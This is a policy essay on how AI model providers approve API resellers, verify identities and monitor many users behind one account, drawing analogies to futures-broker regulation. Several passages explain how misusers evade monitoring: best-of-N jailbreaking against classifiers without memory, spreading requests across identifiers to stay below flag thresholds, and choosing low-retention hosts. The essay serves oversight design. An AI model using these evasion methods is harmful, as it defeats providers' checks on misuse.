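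A coding agent is a program that uses a model to read, write and run code on the user's behalf. Its classification depends on how its maker sells it. If the maker sends requests from its own account and adds its own instructions and tools, the agent is an application, even though the user can ask it for almost anything. If the user supplies their own OpenAI key and runs the program on their computer, the user is OpenAI's direct customer and the maker has not sold them access. If the maker also sells credits that other programs can spend through a connection to its servers, that part of its business is a gateway.

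Coding agents also show that the exemption for applications can't be a judgement that they are safe. An agent that runs commands for hours can do more damage than a chat app, and its heavy, repetitive traffic would make distillation hard to spot. OpenAI still exempts coding agents from prior approval and relies on monitoring, as it has for applications since 2022. That is defensible if approval is mainly for firms whose customers OpenAI can't see.

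### The competition objection

OpenAI sells access to its models directly, so a gateway is both its distributor and its competitor. A gateway also offers rival models, and Huxiu reckons that its users could switch from OpenAI to Claude, Gemini or a Chinese model with almost no effort. OpenAI could therefore refuse a gateway for undercutting OpenAI's prices or steering traffic to rivals, but give safety as the reason.

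Requiring OpenAI's approval might harm competition even if OpenAI never abused that power. Huxiu suggests that the requirement could protect large gateways from newcomers, and considers OpenRouter the best placed to pass. OpenRouter was valued at $1.3 billion in May 2026, and in August the payments company Stripe announced that it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion. A company of that size can pay people to investigate misuse and fill in forms, but a gateway with three staff may not be able to, even if it has never had a bad customer. Huxiu adds that approved gateways may have to follow OpenAI's wishes on prices and customer information.

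The same revision of the policy tightened limits on helping to develop rival models. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement already forbade customers, with some exceptions, from using outputs to develop competing AI models. The new policy also forbids scoring, ranking or filtering material used to train a substitute for OpenAI's models, including on someone else's behalf. A gateway that compares models' answers to decide where to route a request produces such scores. OpenAI permits evaluation and benchmarking, so the gateway may compare the answers, but it would break the policy if it sold the scores to a laboratory training a rival model. OpenAI gives much the same reason as Anthropic, that copied models can lack the original's safeguards, but the ban also protects OpenAI's business.

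OpenAI has a reasonable reply to much of this. Its own monitoring works badly when thousands of people share one gateway's account, so it needs some assurance about the gateway. Requiring approval is also more generous than refusing all resale, which OpenAI could have done. It has a commercial reason to approve gateways, since they bring in customers who might otherwise never pay OpenAI. A firm that OpenAI turns down can still sell other companies' models, or build an application on OpenAI's.

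This seems enough to justify requiring some form of approval, but not approval without published criteria. For exceptions to its bans on particular uses, OpenAI lists the factors it considers, including the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Its sentence on gateways has no such list. If OpenAI refused a small gateway, an outsider would have no good way to tell whether the reason was safety or commercial interest. Publishing the criteria and giving written reasons would help, and would take OpenAI little effort.

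Futures regulation has a similar conflict, because the NFA is an industry body and its members may not want new competitors. Under CFTC regulations, a futures association may restrict membership to firms with a certain amount of capital, or in a certain region, only if the CFTC considers the restriction necessary or appropriate in the public interest. The outside member on each NFA subcommittee is another modest protection.

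### Private approval and public registration

An introducing broker that registers and joins the National Futures Association may deal with any futures commission merchant that accepts it. A gateway that wants to sell models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has to satisfy each company separately, and their requirements may differ. Exclusion is also weaker than in the futures industry. If OpenAI refuses a gateway because it takes no action against customers who request malware, nothing in OpenAI's policy stops that gateway from selling Anthropic's Claude.

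AI companies could copy part of Bylaw 1101 without a regulator. A provider could approve a gateway on condition that it refuses business from any other reseller that lacks approval. This would fit OpenRouter's existing rule against reselling its API access. The gateway is also well placed to make the check, because it can see when one of its customers seems to be serving hundreds of others. But it would need a list of approved firms, and a list for the whole industry would be harder to arrange because competing providers that agreed to exclude a firm might face an antitrust claim. The NFA has a stronger legal basis for excluding firms because, as FIA notes, the Commodity Exchange Act allows it to have mandatory membership rules.

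Private approval does have advantages. OpenAI can change its requirements in a month, as it did between 21 October and 20 November, and can tailor them to what a new model can do. A public registrar would probably take years to write its first rules, and might check little more than criminal records and ownership, which would be a poor guide to whether a gateway can spot misuse.

The biggest difference is in how a refused firm can challenge the decision. The NFA must judge applicants by standards in a statute and follow written procedures. Because it registers firms on behalf of the CFTC, a public agency, a firm it refuses can ask the CFTC to review the decision. Anyone who thinks OpenAI made a mistake in enforcing its usage policies can appeal, but the appeal goes back to OpenAI. It is unclear whether this covers a gateway that was never approved, since a refusal is not obviously enforcement.

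Huxiu reports that OpenAI has promised to base its decisions on documented conduct and risk, and to reconsider a restriction if the restricted firm's behaviour or safeguards improve meaningfully. Developers who offer apps inside OpenAI's own services have less protection, because OpenAI's *Plugin terms* allow it to remove any app "at any time for any reason". But Huxiu notes that OpenAI has not explained how reconsideration would work.

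A gateway's users may also need a way to appeal. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers written for GPT-5, warns that OpenAI can block a safety identifier after a serious violation and "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". If that is still true, OpenAI could not restore a gateway user's access under the same identifier, even if it agreed that the block was a mistake.

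## Checking the identity of end customers

When OpenAI approves a gateway, it learns who runs the gateway but not who the gateway's customers are. In futures trading, a 2003 federal rule makes both the futures commission merchant (FCM) and the introducing broker responsible for identifying the customers they share, but lets either firm rely on the other's work.

### What a broker has to check

Suppose a farmer in Kansas opens an account to trade wheat futures through an introducing broker with two employees. The broker must identify the farmer under a rule from the CFTC and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that deals with money laundering. Under FinCEN's *Rules for Futures Commission Merchants and Introducing Brokers in Commodities* (2020), the broker must get the farmer's name, date of birth, address and taxpayer number before opening the account.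 A foreign customer can give the number of a passport or similar government document instead of a taxpayer number.

The broker also has to verify who the farmer is, but can do so within a reasonable time after opening the account. It might look at a driving licence, or compare the farmer's details with a credit agency's records. It does not have to confirm every detail, but it must confirm enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows the farmer's true identity. Its written procedures must cover what happens if it can't form that belief, including when to close the account and what trading to allow in the meantime.

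FinCEN and CFTC's *Customer Identification Programs For Futures Commission Merchants and Introducing Brokers* (2003) does not require a firm to investigate whether a customer's licence is genuine unless the licence shows obvious signs of fraud, so a firm could accept a good forgery without breaking the rule. The agencies encourage firms to ask for more than one document but do not require it.

The broker must keep the farmer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its notes on how it verified those details for five years after it makes the notes. It can write down the licence's number and dates instead of keeping a copy. It must also tell customers that it is checking their identity, and compare their names with any list of terrorists that the Treasury designates for this rule. The Treasury had designated no such list when staff at the agencies wrote FinCEN's *Questions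 And Answers Regarding The Customer Identification Program Rule*, but brokers separately had to check the Treasury's sanctions lists.

None of this shows whether the farmer intends to launder money, so FinCEN also requires brokers to understand the purpose of each customer relationship and to monitor transactions. Similarly, checking the identity of the student who wants a password stealer wouldn't show what he or she will ask the model for. The check would be more useful after the misuse was discovered. A banned student can get a new email address in a minute, but probably not a new passport, and the check would give the police a name.

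### Relying on another firm's check

The farmer is a customer of both the introducing broker and the FCM, so in principle both have to check the same licence. The rule's reliance provision lets either firm count the other's check as its own.

A US financial firm can rely on another firm to check its customers' identities only if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances. The other firm must be subject to US rules requiring an anti-money-laundering programme and be overseen by a federal financial regulator. It must also sign a contract to certify every year that it has put its programme in place and will carry out the agreed checks. One certificate can cover all the customers the two firms share. The firm doing the checks can follow its own procedures instead of the relying firm's.

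Suppose the introducing broker accepts an obviously forged licence from the farmer. If the FCM met the conditions for reliance, FinCEN and CFTC do not hold it responsible for the broker's mistake. If the FCM never obtained the contract or the annual certificate, it remains responsible for failing to check the farmer. In both cases the introducing broker has presumably failed in its own duty, since the farmer is its customer too. Reliance can therefore relieve one firm of responsibility while another remains responsible for checking the customer's identity.

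An FCM can also hire a company to check identities on its behalf, but it remains solely responsible and has to monitor the contractor's work. The same applies if a foreign broker does the checking. Two industry commenters asked the agencies to permit reliance on foreign firms, especially affiliates of American ones. The agencies refused because they thought this could undermine the law's purpose of fighting money laundering and terrorist financing.

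The agencies expected the rule to cost small introducing brokers very little, because the brokers already collected most of the information. One trade association called the extra cost "insubstantial". This is fairly weak evidence, since the agencies received only three comments, all from industry associations, and no cost data. It is even weaker evidence about AI, because a futures customer brings enough money to make a check worthwhile, while the homework app may earn a few dollars a month from a student, or nothing.

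### Customers behind a pooled account

An FCM must identify the holder of each account. An omnibus account pools the business of another firm's customers but belongs to that firm, so the FCM treats the firm as its customer and does not have to identify the people behind it. FinCEN and the CFTC distinguish this from reliance, in which an FCM depends on someone else to do checks it is required to do, because the FCM has no duty under this rule to check those people.

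An FCM may receive limited information about the people behind an account, mainly to help the other firm keep records. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Question regarding Customer Identification Programs for Futures Commission Merchants* (2006), those people are still not the FCM's customers if the other firm initiates all the trades and they have no direct control of the account.

Firms that handle trades without opening accounts can also fall outside the rule. FinCEN's *Application of the Customer Identification Program Rule* (2007) exempts a broker that only executes a customer's trade and passes it to the broker holding the account. FinCEN's *Guidance on the Application of the Customer Identification Program Rule* (2019) concludes that an introducing broker that introduces no accounts has no customers to identify.

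When the pooled account belongs to another American broker, that broker has to identify its own customers. The checks are weaker when the account belongs to a foreign firm. The FCM must identify the firm, and separate rules require due diligence on such accounts, but whether the people behind the account are identified depends mainly on the law in the firm's own country.

For the student's request, this approach would have Amazon Web Services (AWS) identify only OpenRouter, OpenRouter identify the app's owner, and the app identify the student. This division is sensible if every firm has to do its part. But no rule like FinCEN's requires OpenRouter or the app to identify anyone, so copying only the part that excuses AWS from looking past OpenRouter would leave the student unidentified.

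### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025, OpenAI announced identity checks for organisations. According to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, developers would need a government ID to use some future models, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks. Business verification can compare a company's details with official registration or tax records. Identity verification requires a physical photo ID and sometimes a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. Some products require one check and some require both.

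Both checks apply to the OpenAI account holder. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan described the original version as verifying organisations, not individual users. OpenAI could therefore have the passport details of the homework app's owner but no information about the student. If the app bought access through OpenRouter, OpenAI might not check the app's owner either.

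Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. Under *Identity verification on Claude*, a user shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic requires this only for a few uses, such as access to certain capabilities. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the policy covers Claude's Free, Pro and Max consumer accounts. A student with one of those accounts might have to show a passport, but would not have to when using Claude through the homework app, because only the app or a company above it in the supply chain has an account with Anthropic.

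Anthropic hires Persona Identities to collect and hold the IDs and selfies. In futures terms, this is closer to hiring a contractor than to reliance. Anthropic decides how Persona uses the data and how long Persona keeps it, so if Persona accepted a forged passport, it would be reasonable to treat that as a failure of Anthropic's own check.

The checks also make anonymous use harder. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Some people have good reasons to want anonymity, such as those asking how to leave a violent partner or living under a government that punishes dissent. Anthropic limits the exposure by leaving the images with Persona and promising not to train models on them. But if every app and gateway ran its own check, dozens of companies could hold copies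 of one person's passport, including some with two employees and poor security. Letting firms rely on a single good check would reduce this problem but would not restore full anonymity.

A wrongful refusal can seriously harm a small developer. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, one developer reported that OpenAI rejected their first attempt even though the process had appeared to succeed, and gave them no option to retry. This is only one complaint and may have had a simple explanation. But OpenAI's staff cannot manually override a result or give further details about it, so a developer may never learn why they were rejected. A large company can probably ask its contact at OpenAI for help or use another supplier, while a solo developer may have built their whole product around a model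 that requires verification. Developers who fail verification do keep the access they already had, which limits the harm.

### Restricted access for cyber work

OpenAI checks people more thoroughly before giving them models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. It announced two tiers of its programme, Daybreak Access (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). With Daybreak Blue, some general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models and covers penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission).

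According to OpenAI's overview of the programme, an individual applying for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Red is for approved organisations, with a few exceptions. OpenAI also considers what applicants want to do and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so passing the identity check does not guarantee access.

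The security key protects against stolen credentials, which an identity check cannot do, as the Storm-2139 thefts showed. Someone who steals a Daybreak member's password still can't sign in without the physical key. Software uses API keys instead, so OpenAI also requires API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cyber model, to come from an approved network address. A thief with a copied API key would then also need access to the customer's network.

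Daybreak avoids the problem of unidentified end users by barring members from reselling or proxying their access, or building it into a product for customers. OpenAI's participation terms for organisations allow only the organisation's own personnel to use the access, and make the organisation responsible for everything that happens under its credentials. If a breach leads third parties to bring claims against OpenAI, the organisation generally has to cover them, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply.

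The rules also apply on Amazon Bedrock, where a customer still needs OpenAI's approval. A provider can therefore check a cloud platform's customers if it insists on doing so. The check does not extend beyond those customers, and it works partly because Daybreak has far fewer members than OpenAI has ordinary users.

Security companies that want to serve customers with these models must join a separate partner programme. OpenAI lets partners build approved capabilities into limited workflows, or have trained staff operate the model and give customers the results. According to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*, only the partner has direct access to the model. For example, a hospital could hire a partner to test its network and receive a list of weaknesses without anyone at the hospital prompting the model. The partner would have to confirm that the network belonged to the hospital,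 but OpenAI would not need to identify the hospital's staff, since they could not use the model to attack someone else.

The same arrangement could suit risky biology research, where an approved institution could run the model and share only reviewed results with outside researchers. Identity alone would be a poor test for direct access, because a passport does not show that someone works in a secure laboratory or has a legitimate reason to study a dangerous virus.

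In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it does not expect the extra identification to prevent all misuse. A qualified security researcher can pass every check and then attack a former employer.

### Computing power and the 2024 cloud proposal

Egan and Heim (2023) made the first prominent proposal to apply identity checks to computing power for advanced AI, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the idea from banking. Cloud providers would identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and would work with the government to spot risky ones. Ordinary cloud customers would fall below this threshold and would not be checked. An executive order of January 2021 had already told the US Commerce Department to write identity-check rules for cloud providers, mainly because foreign hackers were renting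 American servers.

The Commerce Department proposed those rules in January 2024. They would have required American cloud infrastructure providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have been responsible for ensuring that each foreign reseller had its own written identification programme, and would have had to stop dealing with any reseller that did not comply. Every year, they would have had to certify their own programmes and their resellers' programmes to the department.

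Under the futures rule, an FCM can never pass responsibility to a foreign firm, so it has a strong reason to do the check itself. The Commerce Department instead accepted that foreign resellers would do much of the checking, but made the American provider supervise them. The second approach is probably more realistic for AI, because a foreign reseller may be the only company that deals with its customers.

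The department had not finalized the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order, from Trump's first term, remained in force, so the department could still finalize the part on identity checks. It does not appear to have done so, in which case the proposal is not binding.

Even if the proposed rule had been made final, it would not have applied to the student, because it covered services on which customers can run software they choose, and sending prompts to a finished model does not normally count as doing so. The rule might have helped with the US-hosted relays that Team Cymru studied, since the hosting companies would have had to identify any foreign customers renting those servers.

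### What a reliance rule for AI would need

A reliance rule for AI would let a provider accept a gateway's check on a customer, or a gateway accept an app's. The hardest condition to copy from finance is that the firm doing the checking must itself be regulated. A futures commission merchant can rely on an introducing broker partly because the broker has its own legal duty and a regulator can punish it for failing. A gateway that OpenAI approves has only promised OpenAI that it will act responsibly. If a law excused OpenAI whenever it relied on a gateway but gave the gateway no legal duty of its own, a bad check might have no legal consequences for anyone.

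The rule would also need a standard for the check. Otherwise, a gateway could claim to verify its users by just emailing them a link. The standard could have several levels, perhaps starting with a working phone number and ending with a government ID and proof of profession, and the provider would specify the level for each model. This would be stricter than the futures approach, which lets each firm design its own procedures around four basic pieces of information. But futures regulators can inspect those procedures, while AI providers often can't inspect a gateway's.

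Annual certification would be the cheapest part. It would force a named firm to state what it does, and a false statement would give the provider a clear reason to end the relationship. But a dishonest reseller would sign a false statement, so someone also has to test whether it is true. FinCEN requires independent testing of a broker's anti-money-laundering programme, either by the broker's own personnel or by a qualified outsider. An outsider would be better for a gateway, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in the gateway's customer list and the gateway has good reason not to show it. The outside auditor could ask for the records behind 200 randomly chosen accounts, then try to open a few accounts with false details.

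Certification and an annual audit could cost a small app like the homework app more than it earns, so it would often make more sense for the app to rely on a larger firm. The student could verify once with a gateway or a specialist company, which would confirm the check to the app without sharing the student's passport. FinCEN's staff already let brokers use digital certificates from third parties, provided the broker makes sure that the issuer checks people as carefully as the broker would. Many of the app's users may also be too young to have suitable ID. The futures rule deals with this by treating the adult who opens a child's account as the customer.

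Accepting credentials from an outside verifier would save the app money and leave fewer companies holding copies of passports. The main drawback is that the verifier might learn which apps each person uses. If the verifier were OpenAI, it would also gain a direct relationship with its competitors' users. An independent verifier that kept no record of where people used their credentials would be better.

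### Borrowed identities and stronger models

People can get around even a careful check by paying someone else to pass it and then taking over the account. OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person makes this more expensive. At a hypothetical but plausible price of $50 per borrowed identity, replacing the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to distil Claude would cost about $1.2 million. A well-funded AI laboratory might pay that, but many resellers would not. A laboratory that bought fewer identities would have to send more traffic through each account, making the accounts easier to notice. An identity check can therefore help monitoring even when it fails to keep the wrong people out.

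Demanding a passport from everyone who wants help with an essay would still be excessive. Making checks stricter as models become more capable is a reasonable answer to the objections about cost and anonymity. OpenAI already does this to some extent. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red members get fewer from the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Most people can keep using general models with standard safeguards, while the relatively few who want those safeguards relaxed face the strictest checks.

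Capability is a less useful guide for distillation, because a laboratory copying Claude may want millions of ordinary answers and no dangerous ones. A threshold based on the volume of requests would work better, similar to Egan and Heim's threshold based on computing power. A provider might ask for ID only when an account sends far more requests than a normal user or small app would. The provider would also have to limit the number of accounts per person, or the laboratory could split its traffic again.

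Providers would also have to revise the thresholds often, because once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, an identity check at OpenAI mostly inconveniences honest people. Neither threshold would cover the student, who sends a single request to an ordinary model through an app that nobody has reason to suspect. To stop that request, some company would have to notice what the student is asking for.

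## Monitoring many users behind one account

To notice what the student is asking for, a company has to read the request or at least scan it with software. Which company can do that depends on how the request reaches the model. That company often sees one account with thousands of people behind it, so it also needs a way to tell them apart.

### Who can read the requests

When a developer buys access directly from OpenAI, OpenAI monitors its use. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. Classifiers (programs that sort requests by how risky they look) flag suspicious material, and according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, staff may then review it.

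Anthropic has a similar rule for its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Under its *Covered Models*, prompts and answers stay on file for at least 30 days on every platform that sells these models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lets a small group of approved staff read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Anthropic could keep flagged text for up to two years.

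On Amazon Bedrock, AWS does the monitoring, even for Claude. A customer whose account is set to retain no data can't use Fable 5 or 5.1 unless it gets an exception. Anthropic decides which customers are eligible for one, so it influences how much AWS can see, though it doesn't see any of that data itself.

Google Cloud's logging rules depend on the model. According to its *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google logs prompts to most of its own models only if a classifier finds something suspicious. It may keep those prompts for up to 90 days and have employees look at them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. For Claude Fable and OpenAI's recent GPT models, Google logs everything for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model provider run automated tools on the logs. Google tells customers that they must share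 Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic tells them that the data stays in Google's cloud. One company's documentation may be out of date, or Anthropic's tools may run inside Google's cloud.

On Microsoft's cloud, who monitors for misuse depends on whose model the customer picks. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and gives OpenAI none of the text. When Microsoft's software finds signs of repeated abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's traffic for another AI model to review, and Microsoft employees may read the sample if necessary. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the Claude service, even on Microsoft's computers, and reviews flagged content itself. Microsoft would monitor the homework app if it used GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic would monitor it if it used Claude, though both models would appear on the same Azure bill.

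The gateway OpenRouter keeps little text by default, but it stores metadata such as the length of each prompt and answer. It also screens all requests for child sexual abuse material, even when customers have asked for nothing to be kept. OpenRouter shows customers which model hosts keep no text, which keep it only to prevent abuse, and which keep it on other terms, and it lets customers avoid any host. This is a reasonable privacy feature, but someone misusing a model can also use it to find the host that keeps the least text.

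| Route to the model | Who runs the checks | Who may read flagged text | Text kept by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directly | OpenAI | OpenAI | All, up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | All, at least 30 days |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | All, up to 30 days |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | Normally nobody | Mostly flagged text only, up to 30 days |
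| Claude Fable or recent GPT models on Google Cloud | Google and the model provider | Google | All, up to 30 days |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Text selected for human review |
| Claude Fable on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | All, at least 30 days |
| OpenRouter | OpenRouter for some material, then the model's host | Depends on the host | Mainly metadata at OpenRouter |

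### What zero data retention removes

Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the company running the model does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them. Human reviewers then have nothing to read, and software can't compare today's request with last week's.

Software can still check each request as it arrives. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer with zero retention may get an error when a single request looks suspicious. Microsoft may also continue automated review after agreeing not to store a customer's text. OpenAI makes some exceptions to zero retention. It keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. After telling a customer in writing, it can also start keeping and reviewing that customer's flagged text if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

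Under zero retention, monitoring is least effective against misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests could block 299 of them and let the 300th through, with no way to link them to one person. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave a subtler example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An honest administrator could ask any of these questions, but together they may suggest an attack.

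OpenAI makes customers who choose zero retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies, which shifts some of the monitoring to those customers. This is sensible for a bank with a security department, but much less so for the homework app.

### How OpenAI's safety identifiers work

Suppose the homework app buys access directly from OpenAI. OpenAI can read the student's request but sees only the app's account, unless the app sends a safety identifier.

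The app makes a code for each student by putting their email address or username through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same output but is hard to reverse. It then attaches the code to each of the student's requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the app can use a session code for visitors who have not logged in. OpenAI doesn't carry the code over from one session or type of connection to another, so the app has to send the same one each time.

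OpenAI then sorts requests by level of risk. If an account repeatedly reaches a high level, OpenAI returns an error and sends the account holder a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can act against one person instead. It may start by delaying an answer while it runs more checks. When it is highly confident that someone has broken its policies, it blocks that person's identifier from its models. OpenAI currently says these blocks apply to suspicious biological or chemical activity.

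The student's password stealer would probably fall under OpenAI's separate cybersecurity procedure for the models it considers most capable of cyberattacks. If the app sends no identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the entire organisation. If it does, OpenAI may cut off only the student, after human review and warnings. A developer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven days are up.

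In November 2026, OpenAI's documentation still recommended identifiers without requiring them. An honest app has a good reason to use them, because otherwise one student's misuse could take it offline for everyone. But its owner may not know about them until the first warning arrives. A complicit app could send a new identifier with every request, so that one heavy misuser would look like hundreds of people who each asked a single question. OpenAI can't easily check that an identifier belongs to a real person, but it could treat an account as suspicious if its identifiers almost never repeat.

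OpenAI also tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because a new account would give them a new code. It suggests making users log in, perhaps through an existing Google or LinkedIn account, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further. Developers have to do most of this work, because only they know who is signing up for their apps.

### Passing identifiers up and warnings down

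If the app sends its requests through a gateway, the gateway has to pass the identifier on. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway that does this. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, an app sends one identifier, and Vercel puts it in whichever field the company serving the model expects. It does this for OpenAI's models on Azure and Bedrock, for Claude on several clouds, and for models served by Meta. If the first host fails, Vercel sends the identifier with the request to another host.

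The company that receives the code still has to use it. AWS's published procedure for Bedrock is to question or suspend the account holder, with no separate step for blocking one of the account holder's users. So if Vercel sent the student's request to Claude on Bedrock, AWS might have the student's code and still question or suspend Vercel. Vercel could at least use the code to identify the app and the user who sent the request.

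Providers also have to pass warnings back down the chain. OpenAI lets developers route notices about a warned or blocked identifier straight to the team that handles investigations or support. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a separate alert system for AI agents that may have misread their instructions. The developer's software receives an alert number and uses it to look up the request and a general category, such as potentially unintended data transfer or potentially unintended destructive activity. The developer can then find the request in its own records and ask the user what happened.

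These agent alerts do not show that a user did anything wrong, and OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The system also doesn't cover one of OpenAI's two main ways of requesting text. An alert can arrive after the agent has deleted the files, and for customers with zero retention, the description of the concern may be blank. But the same method would work for reporting misuse, since the app can find the student from a request number that reveals nothing to anyone else. If a gateway holds the OpenAI account, the alert goes to the gateway, which must work out which app to tell.

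Anthropic is testing a feature that goes further, called user profiles. Each profile is a record of a person or company that a business serves through Claude. An "application" profile is for a person who uses a product built on Claude, and a "passthrough" profile is for a company to which the business resells access. A request can include the profile's number. According to Anthropic, a business can also create a link that sends its customer to a verification portal, and Anthropic can approve a profile or withdraw its approval. A safety identifier shows only that two requests came from the same user, while a verified profile could also show who the user is and whether that user is another reseller.

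### A gateway with 40,000 users

With user identifiers, a provider can see when a few users account for many of the flags. Suppose a gateway has 40,000 users who each send 100 requests, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless requests. The four million requests then produce about 4,000 false flags. Suppose also that 20 of the users are misusers, that half of each one's requests are harmful, and that the classifier catches 80 percent of those. Each misuser then collects about 40 flags, and the 20 together collect about 800.

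A provider that sees only the gateway's total would count about 4,800 flags instead of 4,000. It couldn't be sure the extra flags came from misuse, because the total would be the same if there were no misusers and the classifier's error rate rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Even if it were sure, it would have to cut off 40,000 people to stop the 20 misusers.

With identifiers, it can count flags for each user. If the false flags fall at random, the honest users would look like this:

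| False flags on one user | Honest users expected |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 36,200 |
| 1 | About 3,600 |
| 2 | About 180 |
| 3 | About 6 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 5 or more | 0.003 |

If the provider investigates everyone with at least five flags, it will almost certainly find all twenty misusers and no honest users. The classifier is no more accurate, and 4,000 of its 4,800 flags are still wrong. The identifiers help because the wrong flags are spread across thousands of people, while each persistent misuser receives many flags.

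In practice, false flags would cluster on certain users. A computer security teacher might send 100 requests about malware in a day, and if the classifier wrongly flagged a tenth of them, the teacher would have ten flags. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate research. Crossing the threshold therefore justifies a closer look by a person, but not an automatic and permanent block.

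A misuser can also avoid the threshold by opening more accounts. If they spread 50 bad requests over ten identifiers, each identifier gets an average of four flags, just below the threshold of five. About a third of the ten would still reach it, because the classifier would catch all five of their bad requests. With 20 identifiers, none would carry more than three bad requests, and almost none could reach the threshold. The provider could lower the threshold to three, but it would then wrongly investigate about six honest people. Even then, a misuser with 50 identifiers would send one bad request from each, and most of those identifiers would have a single flag, like the 3,600 honest users.

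To catch this misuser, somebody has to work out that the identifiers belong to the same user. If all of them are at one gateway, the gateway might notice that they share a payment card or network address. If the misuser opens one account at each of ten gateways, no gateway will see anything unusual. OpenAI would receive all ten sets of requests and might notice that they resembled each other. If the misuser also used Claude and Gemini, the companies could see the whole pattern only by sharing information.

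Companies could share information about flagged accounts without exchanging any prompts. A gateway might share a code made from a payment card, along with the number of flags on the account. Hashed email addresses could work too, since two gateways that hash the same address in the same way will get the same code. But anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for matches, so the codes would be less anonymous than they appear. A gateway can prevent this by adding a secret to each address before hashing it, but its codes will then match another gateway's only if both use the same secret.

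Counting flags would never catch the student, who sends one bad request and gets at most one flag. Only a check that blocks the request immediately, or a model that refuses it, can stop the student.

### Disclosed accounts and large traders

Under the CFTC's Rule 1.57, an introducing broker must open each customer's account with a futures commission merchant (FCM) on a "fully disclosed" basis, so it cannot put all its customers behind a single account. A Kansas farmer who deals mainly with a two-person broker therefore has an account in the farmer's own name on the FCM's books.

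Omnibus accounts are mainly for other futures commission merchants and foreign brokers, which keep their own records of each customer's trades. Futures law therefore lets a firm pool customers' trades only if it can keep track of those customers itself. AI providers do almost the reverse when they let even the smallest app send all its users' requests through one account with no user identifiers. A provider could copy the futures rule by requiring identifiers or profiles from any intermediary that has not shown it can monitor its own users.

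Because a trader can have accounts at several brokers, the CFTC also collects reports on large positions. Under Part 17 of its rules, a futures commission merchant (FCM) must report daily on accounts whose positions reach a certain size and identify their owners and controllers on Form 102. If the reporting level is 150 contracts and a trader holds 200 at each of three brokers, all three report the trader, and the CFTC can add the positions to get a total of 600. An FCM must also combine accounts that the same person owns or controls when deciding whether to report, so a trader can't avoid being reported by splitting a position among accounts at one firm.

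These reports also cover pooled accounts. The firm whose customers are in an omnibus account has to report its own large traders, so the regulator can identify them even though the broker carrying the account may never learn their names.

Gateways may not want to show their customer lists to OpenAI, a competitor. A gateway could instead report suspicious users to a neutral body that also received reports from other gateways and providers. Companies already report child sexual abuse material this way, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The United States has no regulator that collects similar reports about people who use AI models to write malware.

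The futures system has the same weakness as the flag threshold. A trader with 140 contracts at each of three brokers holds 420 in total, but no broker has to report the trader. The CFTC can demand more information from brokers and traders, but it first needs a reason to ask. Adding up reports across firms works only if firms also report amounts that seem too small to matter on their own.

Under Rule 1.73, FCMs that are members of a clearing house must also set trading limits for each customer account, based on factors such as the size of its orders and positions. They must automatically screen electronic orders against these limits and check that accounts stay within them during the day and overnight. An AI provider could similarly cap the number of requests from each identifier or profile until it knew more about the user. This would slow distillation and the use of stolen keys without anyone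 having to read prompts.

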